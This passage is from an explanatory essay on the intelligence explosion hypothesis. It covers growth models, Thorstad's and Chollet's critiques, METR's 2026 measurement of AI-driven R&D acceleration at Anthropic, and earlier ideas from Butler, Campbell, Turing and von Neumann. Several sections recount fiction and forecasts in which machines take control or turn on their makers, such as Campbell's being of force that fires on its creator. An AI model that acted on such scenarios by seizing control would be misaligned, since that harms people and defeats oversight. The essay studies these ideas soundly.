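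Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the amount of research needed to keep Moore's law going rose about eighteenfold. He concludes that recalcitrance rose, but in Bostrom's units it fell. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies capacity by about three million, so by the end each year added about three million times as much capacity as at the beginning, for eighteen times the effort. Each added unit of capacity took far less research than before, though somewhat more than Bostrom assumed. The correction for hardware is therefore modest, and Thorstad's case depends on his other point, that machines do not become more intelligent in proportion to their hardware.

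Bostrom's other reasons to expect low recalcitrance are less persuasive. Developers could give a machine far more to read, such as the whole Library of Congress, or run it on more computers. They might also be a single software insight away from success. In the online reading group *Superintelligence 6*, one participant found the case for faster takeoffs weak, because unused data and unused hardware can each provide only a one-time gain, and both had probably been used up already. The case for speed then depends on a huge rise in optimization power. Thorstad adds that suggesting a single insight could be decisive merely restates the hope of an explosion. Such an insight is possible, but Bostrom gave no evidence that it is likely.

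### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He mainly objected that believers in an explosion imagine a "brain in jar" that can become more and more intelligent regardless of its situation. He saw intelligence as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

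He also denied that general intelligence exists, and cited a theorem that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. The theorem is correct. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then even after a thousand heads in a row the next toss is as likely to be tails as heads, and nobody can learn anything from past tosses.

But the real world has regularities, and some methods are better than others at finding them. MIRI illustrates this with an old rule that estimates the probability of another head, after *M* heads and *N* tails, as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73 percent. It cannot detect that a coin is strictly alternating between heads and tails, which a person would soon notice. People are more general still,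 and the theorem does not rule out a machine more general than people.

Chollet pointed out that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably fail to control it, and that children who grow up without human company never acquire language. Yudkowsky replied that people could still learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly airplanes. He added that children may need human company only because nearly all of them have always had it, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without it. His best example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days taught itself to play Go far better than any human, without studying human games.

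Go is an unusually favorable case, because the program knows the rules exactly and can play millions of games against itself. A machine that designs machines has to test its designs, which may take chips, electricity and time. Chollet is therefore right that a designer depends on its surroundings, and they may limit how fast it can progress, but he does not show that an explosion is impossible.

The reply also shows how far Yudkowsky had moved from Good by 2017. He preferred to ask how a mind's power grows with more resources and further work on it, whoever does the work. A machine repeatedly redesigning itself was "only one input" to that question.

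### Thorstad on diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence could then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Fast growth often ends. For example, in 1960 researchers fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026, but forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

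Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs in the United States for every billion dollars they spent on research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they got less than one. He argues that smarter researchers would still face diminishing returns, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the people working on them.

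Bottlenecks are a separate difficulty. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. In hardware, that remaining part might be mining materials, building factories or generating power. Hardware also has physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across, and packing more of them into the same space produces more heat than the circuit can safely withstand.

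Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

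This last argument is strong against anyone who infers intelligence directly from computing power, as Kurzweil came close to doing. But it again depends on how intelligence is measured. Thorstad measures progress in chess and Go by Elo rating, a scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds, and it isn't clear which of the two corresponds to intelligence.

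Diminishing returns alone do not settle whether an intelligence explosion would occur. That depends on whether the amount of work a machine can do grows faster than the difficulty of improving it. Suppose good ideas become harder to find, so that each doubling of a machine's ability takes 50 percent more work than the last, but each doubling also doubles the machine's rate of work. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, it takes 50 percent longer than the one before, and progress slows.

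Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson defend the hypothesis against such criticisms in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). They distinguish a weak version from a strong one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, with stronger arguments for it and weaker objections to it. They support the strong version with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur.

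In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a critic questioned the assumption that twice as much computing means twice as many AI researchers. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of a talented engineer named Ava. A company that can copy her gets an equally good engineer each time, whereas a company that hires has to settle for weaker candidates as the good ones run out. The critic agreed that a few copies would help in proportion to their number, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini has the stronger argument for small numbers of copies, but an intelligence explosion would need very large numbers, where the critic's worry has more force.

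Thorstad's objections are also stronger against an explosion that takes machines far beyond human intelligence than against a shorter one. He concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that takes people only "a hop, skip or jump" past what they know. A brief burst of progress could still meet Good's 1962 definition of "explosive".

### Good's "unquestionably"

None of the restatements supports Good's word "unquestionably". Chalmers claims only "at least a prima facie case", provided nothing intervenes. Yudkowsky, who defends the explosion at greatest length, notes that many people have questioned "Good's unquestionable", and he presents the size of the returns as an open problem. He wanted each side to say what its view of those returns implied about the past, such as the history of chip-making or human evolution, so that the record could prove some of those views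 wrong.

Good could not have derived the missing premise from his definition, which compares the machine with people and does not specify how much harder its next improvement will be than its last. People can learn that only by measuring how much work successive improvements take. In 1965 no machine had improved another machine's design, so Good had no such improvements to measure.

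## Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion or a singularity

Good's "explosion" and Ulam's "singularity" are different mathematical claims. One equation is enough to show the difference:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*ᵖ

Here *I* is a machine's intelligence on some scale, *t* is the time in years, and d*I*/d*t* is how fast *I* rises. The constant *c* sets the pace. The exponent *p* determines how much a gain in intelligence speeds up the next gain, and Good never proposed a value for it. Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 per year. Intelligence at first grows by 10 percent a year for every value of *p*, but the curves for different values soon separate.

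| *p* | Formula for *I* | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/20)² | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1 | *e* to the power *t*/10 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| 2 | 10/(10 − *t*) | 2 | Infinite | Meaningless (−1) |

All three curves get steeper over time, so Ulam's words "ever accelerating" fit each of them. When *p* is 0.5, the yearly gains get larger but shrink as a percentage of what the machine already has. When *p* is 1, the percentage stays the same, which is exponential growth. When *p* is greater than 1, the percentage rises and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time blow-up.

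The blow-up comes 1/(*c*(*p* − 1)) years after the start. If *p* is only 1.1, it comes in year 100. By year ten that curve has reached 2.87, close to the exponential curve's 2.72, so someone with ten years of slightly inaccurate measurements could not tell whether a singularity was ahead.

When *p* is 2, the infinity is a pole. No value of *p* produces Ulam's essential singularity at a finite date.

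Good's term "explosion" requires less than "singularity" does. He took it from nuclear physics, where *p* is 1 and *c* goes from negative to positive at the critical size. A bomb explodes without anything becoming infinite. In 1962 Good defined "explosive" only as far faster than anything before, so exponential growth with a large enough *c* would qualify.

A singularity also depends less than an explosion on how one measures intelligence. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it no longer looks like an explosion. But if *I* becomes infinite in year ten, so does its logarithm. Predicting a singularity is therefore more definite than predicting an explosion, and easier to refute.

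### Why nothing follows the curve to infinity

When *p* is 2, each doubling takes half of the time remaining before the blow-up. At *I* = 1,000, the next doubling takes less than two days. After sixty doublings, the next would have to take about a seventh of a billionth of a second. Light travels only four centimeters in that time, and a machine cannot redesign itself before a signal has crossed it. The machine would run short of memory, electricity or raw materials long before then.

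Multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by (1 − *I*/*M*) stops the growth at a ceiling *M*. If *M* is a million, the machine still improves at 99 percent of its unlimited speed when *I* reaches 10,000, about eight hours before the date when the original equation becomes infinite. In the year before that date, *I* rises from 10 to more than 10,000. Good would surely have called this an explosion, although nothing becomes infinite. So an infinity in a model can still be a useful warning that something will change very fast around a certain date.

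But a curve can also stop fitting the data long before it nears any physical limit, if one gain no longer leads to the next, as happened with the best-known curve of this kind.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a short paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a formula to them:

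*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* gives the underlying model as d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*¹⁺ᵏ, where *N* is the number of people, *t* is the year, and the best value for *k* is about 1. The model is therefore the growth equation with *p* close to 2.

Von Foerster and his two colleagues chose it because they argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect and feed itself better than a small one. Animals in a crowded environment compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as it gets larger. Among people, the three argued, a larger population would bring better technology, which would support still more people. This is much like Good's loop, with people in place of machines.

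The formula gives 2.8 billion people at the start of 1960, when the real number was roughly 3 billion. It kept working for decades. Umpleby lists follow-ups including a 1975 article, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and one from 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday. But for the start of 2025, the formula gives 96 billion, about twelve times the real number.

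The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Even the end of that margin, in the spring of 2032, is too soon for the formula's prediction to come true.

Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The world did not run out of food or space. Better technology kept more people alive, as the model assumed, but it no longer sped up population growth.

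The growth rate departed from the formula well before the total did. According to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026), the formula implied a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. In 1990 it required growth of 2.7 percent a year, but the real rate was below 2 percent and had been falling since the 1960s. The total still looked right because the population had earlier grown faster than the formula required.

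Cohen's criticism is fair to the formula but not to the whole paper, whose last part proposes a "peoplo-stat", a way to hold the population steady by reducing the average family to slightly more than two children. One suggestion it mentions is heavy taxes on larger families. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, likewise reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek. The three scientists did expect population control to be extraordinarily difficult, and they did not foresee that so many families would become smaller without it.

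The paper's best evidence for the equation was its agreement with two thousand years of population data. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population figures of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But that agreement could not show that people would go on responding to better technology in the same way. The formula also fails in the distant past, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

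### Solomonoff's artificial scientists

The American machine learning theorist Ray Solomonoff applied similar mathematics to AI in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that people would first build a machine about as good as a person at science and then make many copies of it. The copies would join human computer scientists in making computers cheaper, so people could afford more copies.

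He described this with two equations:

d*S*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *S*

*S* is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, with the human community alone set at 1. *R* is yearly spending on artificial researchers, and *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the money buys. In the second, the rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to *S*. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173 so that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, as he thought they were doing in 1985.

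Together the two equations give

d*S*/d*t* = *A*(*S*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Once *S* is large, the *S*² term dominates, so growth again has *p* = 2 and the research community becomes infinite in a finite time. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.62 years if *R* is 1, which is enough money to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the initial price. It takes 11.11 years with a tenth of that budget and 21.51 years with a hundredth, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

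He guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the human community was equivalent to 10,000 such machines. By 2025, those 10,000 machines would cost $100 million in total. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to infinity in about 11 years, around 2036, if someone had worked out how to program the machines. He thought the general theory this required might take one to fifty years.

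Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and that the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. But he thought it very likely that the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. For comparison, he asked readers to imagine that relativity, cars, airplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers had all arrived in the same year.

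The weak point is his second equation, which implies that eighteen times as many researchers would make the price of computing fall eighteen times as fast. But the doubling time of Moore's law stayed roughly the same through the eighteenfold increase in research that Thorstad reported. Each researcher was contributing less and less to the growth rate, which the equation doesn't account for.

In an afterthought, however, Solomonoff argued that a machine with *n* times the computing power would be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share everything they knew, whereas human scientists have to talk to one another. Later models usually leave out this advantage and focus on the difficulty of finding new ideas.

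### Returns to software research

Solomonoff's machines improve themselves through cheaper hardware, which has to be made in factories. Economists and AI researchers now focus more on software, because a company can immediately copy a better program onto the computers it already has. The important number in their models is the return to research, often called *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

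Suppose AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Let *E* be software efficiency and *W* the total research done so far, so that *E* = *W*ʳ and research is added at a rate proportional to *E*. With suitable units, it follows that

d*E*/d*t* = *r* × *E*^(2 − 1/*r*)

This is the original growth equation with *p* = 2 − 1/*r*. If doubling the research exactly doubles efficiency, *r* and *p* are both 1 and growth is exponential. If it more than doubles efficiency, *p* is above 1 and the model blows up. If *r* is two-thirds, *p* is 0.5, and growth continues at a falling percentage rate. As long as ideas are the only thing research needs, the answer to the question Good left open therefore depends on whether *r* is above or below 1.

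Research also needs experiments, which take computing power. If a researcher thinks of a better way to train a model, someone has to train a model that way to find out whether it works. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for research. By this formula, if the number of researchers doubles and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by only 46 percent.

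With this formula and a fixed amount of compute, *p* becomes 1.55 − 1/*r*, so a blow-up requires *r* to be above about 1.8. Doubling the research would have to make software about 3.5 times as efficient, instead of just over twice.

Even this may be too optimistic, because in the formula more labor always helps. Suppose a laboratory can run only a hundred experiments a month. A thousand excellent researchers would choose better experiments than ten, but after the laboratory has found the best hundred, more researchers add nothing. But better software can reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same computers could run more of them. That would lower the required return again.

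Past progress in AI is a poor guide to which effect is stronger, because the number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length and the amount of compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, spending on compute also drives progress in algorithms, so slower growth in compute would slow AI progress.

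Their model rules out a singularity from software alone by assumption. The data to 2025 fit that assumption well enough but do not test it, because AI systems did only a small part of the research in those years.

### What METR found at Anthropic

People can now measure the loop Good described. The fullest attempt so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models.

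METR estimated that Anthropic had improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

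The result depends on how one analyzes the scores. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across methods, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

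Other explanations are hard to exclude. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that models trained to reason before they answer improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but it found no acceleration on a fourth. These models appeared around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. People could have produced the acceleration by adopting a better method, without much help from the models.

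Tadepalli objects specifically to the 80 percent figure. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses to train its models, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy them more compute. Counting this extra compute separately, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

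If AI is the reason Anthropic buys more compute, AI is also indirectly responsible for the resulting progress. But AI did not design that part of the improvement. Anthropic paid for it, and it can continue only as long as the company can find more money, chips and electricity.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

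The share of research work that AI leads is not the same as the speed of research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would go only a third faster. The remaining work still includes some of the most important. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

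METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial that isolates the effect of a better model. Two METR researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. Those using the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using the older one reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

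Random assignment makes it unlikely that the engineers using the newer model were simply better. But the trial was a pilot with a single task, in which participants could tell within minutes whether a change had helped. Judging whether a new research direction is worth a year of work is much harder, and the trial did not test that.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

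The first step separates software from training compute, since both make models better. Suppose software used to account for half of the rate of improvement. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double. If software used to account for two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

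The second step accounts for experiments. She assumes that labor and experiment compute are equally important, so doubling software progress with the same compute takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. In the third step, she notes that faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so the researchers need a growing speed-up to keep the new pace. She estimates that it would take roughly ten times as much labor today.

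Anthropic employees had informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. This agreement is encouraging for Cotra's model but doesn't strongly confirm it, because people are poor judges of how long work would have taken without a tool they use every day, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain. The speed-up of 1.8 times in METR's trial does not contradict her, because the comparison group also had AI, in the form of an older model. Four successive improvements of that size would multiply to about ten.

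Cotra's third step is important for Good's argument. A doubled pace of progress would gradually slow again as ideas became harder to find if AI stopped getting better at research, but progress will speed up further if AI improves at it quickly enough. In her subtitle, Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year" if the acceleration compounds.

### What one speed-up can show about the next

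The growth equation shows why this kind of extrapolation can give such an early date. When *p* is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises to infinity, and the time it takes to double equals the time left after that doubling before it becomes infinite. In the example with *p* = 2, growth starts at 10 percent a year, reaches 20 percent in year five and becomes infinite five years later.

This makes it possible to apply the equation to METR's estimates without knowing *p*. Suppose that the index works like a logarithm of ability, so a steady rise in points means exponential growth. The midpoint of METR's earlier period was around the end of 2024, and the midpoint of the later one was in April 2026, about 16 months afterward.

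| Speed-up between the two periods | Date of the blow-up in the equation |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2039 |
| 1.4 times | 2029 |
| 1.9 times | Autumn 2027 |
| 2.9 times | End of 2026 |

These dates illustrate how much the answer depends on the size of one uncertain speed-up, and are not forecasts. The same measurements also fit an equation with *p* = 1, which has no blow-up, if *c* rose once when AI became useful for research and then stayed at its new level. Two growth rates are not enough to distinguish between these cases, and even von Foerster's formula, which fit 24 estimates, later failed.

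METR's results show that part of Good's loop now exists. AI systems help people build better AI systems, probably enough to affect the pace of progress. This help also came sooner than some specialists expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But people still direct the work, and nobody has shown that each speed-up will produce another at least as large.

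To find that out, researchers would have to measure the growth rate again for several generations of models and separate the effect of AI from that of additional compute. They would also need to know what might slow the process down. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

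## Who had the ideas earlier

Good and Ulam can only have been first with something definite, and people who speak of "the singularity" may mean any of four claims:

- Machines will surpass people.
- Machines will design better machines.
- This process will speed itself up.
- Technology as a whole is accelerating toward a break in human history.

Other writers had made most of these claims before Ulam's sentence of 1958 and Good's paper of 1959.

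### Butler's machines

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that machines would succeed people as the dominant creatures on earth and that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He applied Darwin's theory, published less than four years earlier, to machines. He argued that machines were advancing much faster than animals because people select machines for usefulness more promptly than natural selection acts on animals. People were also giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that, he wrote, would do for them what intellect does for humans. He expected people to become the inferior race "in the course of ages" and to live much as well-treated horses and dogs do.

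Butler also came close to the second claim. He noted that machinery was already "begetting machinery", because factories used machines to make machines, though he expected machines to depend on people for reproduction until the machines developed organs of a kind he could hardly imagine. But a lathe that cuts parts for another lathe does not design it. In the letter, people make all the improvements, so machines can improve only as fast as human inventors improve them.

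In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), he reworked the letter into *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise by a fictional author. This author supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years and points out how far machines have come in the last thousand. He fears no existing machine, only "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". He says that machines are changing fast, but not that the change is speeding up or that progress in machines makes further progress easier. He wants to destroy the more advanced machines while people still can, because he thinks it will never be safe to trust "the moral sense of any machine".

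One passage is closer to Vinge than to Good. The fictional author thinks a new kind of mind might arise, as different from all known minds as an animal's is from a vegetable's. He writes that trying to define it would be absurd because human experience could not help us conceive of it. Vinge made the same point with his goldfish analogy more than a century later.

The American botanist Asa Gray compared machines with species before Butler did. In 1860 he described how poorly adapted boats go out of use and "become extinct species". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, calls this perhaps the first published analogy of its kind. But Gray was explaining natural selection and made no forecast about boats.

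### Machine designers in fiction

The plot of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", depends on the difference between making machines and designing them. Robots do most of the work in the factory that produces robots, but only people have the formula for the living material. When the robots rebel, the formula is the last thing the surviving humans have to bargain with.

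*Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) describes *Automata*, a story the British writer S. Fowler Wright published in *Weird Tales* in 1929. Wright extends the accelerating technology of his day into the far future, where machines no longer need people to service them. They reproduce, design their own offspring and replace the human race. Wright compares people of the early twentieth century to the first ape that pulled branches together for shelter and could not have foreseen a cathedral. The story combined accelerating technology with machines that design machines 64 years before Vinge quoted Ulam and Good in the same essay.

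In *The Last Evolution*, the American writer John W. Campbell (1932) describes a series of machines that design their successors. Aliens invade the solar system in 2538, when Earth's machines are already "far more intelligent" than people. The machines pool their knowledge and build a new scientific machine, F-1, in a day. F-1 follows up a human scientist's hunch about hydrogen and builds a smaller machine, F-2, which runs on the complete annihilation of matter. The effort wrecks F-1's generators. F-2 decides they are not worth repairing, because "my type is better", and absorbs F-1. Within days F-2 has built a being of pure force that drives the invaders away, but too late to save humanity.

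Campbell also dramatized the problem behind Good's condition that the machine be docile. F-2's first being of force announces that it can "exist quite alone" and fires on its maker. F-2 dodges and destroys the being with a beam from the enormous power plant that produced it. The next being is friendly, but Campbell does not explain what F-2 did differently.

The series in the story does not accelerate without limit, however. F-2 tells the story some 125,000 years later, when the beings of force number countless millions but have apparently designed nothing better than themselves. The steps do not keep getting shorter either, since F-2 spends many hours on the last one. Campbell called it the *last* evolution, and his story has a limit of the kind Good worried about in 1962, though a very high one.

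Campbell came closer to Good's loop in *The Machine*, a 1935 story he published under a pseudonym. According to Taylor and Dorin, the people of a distant planet build a thinking machine and give it the task of making better versions of itself, which is almost exactly what Good proposed in 1959. The resulting machine meets everyone's basic needs. People then become less intelligent and less able to look after themselves, and they treat the machine as a god until it leaves for their own good.

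Good wrote in 1965 that people seldom made the point outside science fiction, and he was right to credit science fiction. Its writers had been using machines as designers in their plots for more than thirty years. Good evidently read some science fiction, since the same paper cites a story, but he may not have known Wright's or Campbell's.

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal was more cautious. In a speculative book written in 1929, the year of Wright's story, he imagined space colonies that build copies of themselves. He also expected people to create artificial life, but to stay in charge of its design. Taylor and Dorin report that he thought it would be "not allowed to evolve freely except for experimental purposes".

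### Good's debt to Turing

Turing influenced Good more than any novelist did, and not only through the comparison with an atomic pile. In 1951 Good replied to Hartree that an older machine could think for itself if a future one could. Turing had given the same answer to the same passage of Hartree's book a year earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (reprinted in Copeland 2004, *The Essential Turing*). Turing's example was the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never finished.

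Good may have taken this argument from Turing's article, or he may have known it since the war. He later recalled talking with Turing at Bletchley about machines that could play chess. Those conversations could well have given him the idea that a machine might rival human thought, but a machine does not have to design anything to play chess.

Turing's 1950 article also describes a machine that programs itself. Good used this ability in 1951 as the sign that a machine had caught up with people. Turing wrote that a machine could help write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and alter its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

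Turing's comparison with an atomic pile was about how many ideas a mind produces in response to one. He thought that most human minds are below the critical size, because an idea presented to such a mind produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a small proportion are above it and may turn a single idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely below it. But a person whose ideas multiply in this way does not become more intelligent or produce a more intelligent person. Turing's chain reaction takes place inside one mind and does not involve designing another, whereas Good applied the critical size to the machine and discussed it alongside a chain of machines that design other machines. Turing did not regard his comparison as a convincing argument, and called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

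Turing came closer to Good's loop when he discussed how to build a machine that learns like a child. The experimenter teaches one machine, sees how well it learns, then tries another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would correct it. The process would be Good's loop if a machine that had finished its education took over the experimenter's job, but Turing left that job to a person.

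### Turing on machines that take control

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951, Turing went further than he had in the article and imagined a machine that remembers what it has done and how well it turned out, and uses a crude rule to choose what to do next. Late in its education, the machine would probably investigate the rule itself and might replace it with a much better one. Good later called this type II learning.

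Turing then supposed that people could build such machines. He thought the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He wrote that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Copeland calls this ending "comic-strip stuff", but he also takes it as a sign of how well Turing understood the potential of computers when the existing ones were tiny.

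Turing made the first claim outright in the talk, which also contains a hint of the third, because machines that sharpen one another's wits would presumably get better at doing so. But he did not describe machines designing their successors or argue that the improvement would accelerate. Good is also unlikely to have taken the loop from the printed version. Turing's mother published the text in her 1959 biography of him, after Good had given the lecture behind his IBM paper in December 1958.

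Turing put the first claim to a wider public on 15 May 1951, in one of five BBC radio talks about computers. If a machine could think, he said, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede people, but said it was much closer. He thought that if it happened at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years, whereas Good's forecasts were in decades.

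*Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) shows how far Turing's views were from those of the other speakers. The broadcasts discussed Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Hartree agreed with her, and said that even a program that alters itself carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Newman had reservations, because a programmer may be unable to predict what a complicated program will do. Turing rejected the usual reading of the remark. He said that a programmer does not need to foresee the results of a program, just as a person who plants a seed does not need to understand how it grows.

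This disagreement matters for the second claim because, if Hartree was right, a machine could design only what its programmers already knew how to design, and no series of better machines could begin. According to Jones, a talk on that station had an estimated audience of about 90,000 in 1949, so the idea that machines might surpass people was already public. One reviewer complained that Turing was misusing the word "think".

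### Von Neumann's threshold and Ashby's amplifier

Von Neumann came closer to Good's loop than anyone else in science. He began with a puzzle that he discussed in a lecture in September 1948 and again at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Living things have descendants more complex than themselves, but it seems that each generation of machines must be simpler than the last. A machine that builds another needs a description of it and the equipment to carry out that description, which seems to make the builder more complicated than what it builds.

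Von Neumann's solution uses a machine with three parts and a tape. The first part builds whatever the tape describes, the second copies the tape, and the third controls the other two and puts the copied tape into the new machine. If the tape describes these three parts, the machine builds a copy of itself. If it also describes an extra part, the machine builds something more complex than itself. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a threshold of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. In the Illinois lectures he called this threshold a "critical size" and said that above it the process could become "explosive".

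Good used these two terms together ten years later. He is unlikely to have found them in the Illinois lectures, which were not published until 1966, and anyone who knew about chain reactions could have come up with the same words. The first lecture, which contains the threshold, had been in print since 1951.

The machines in von Neumann's series grow in complexity, not intelligence. Someone has to add the extra part to the tape, or a random change has to produce it, as in evolution. A machine far above the threshold could be extremely complicated and still be unable to work out how to improve itself. In Good's loop, the machine works out the improvement itself, so a more intelligent machine can make a larger improvement.

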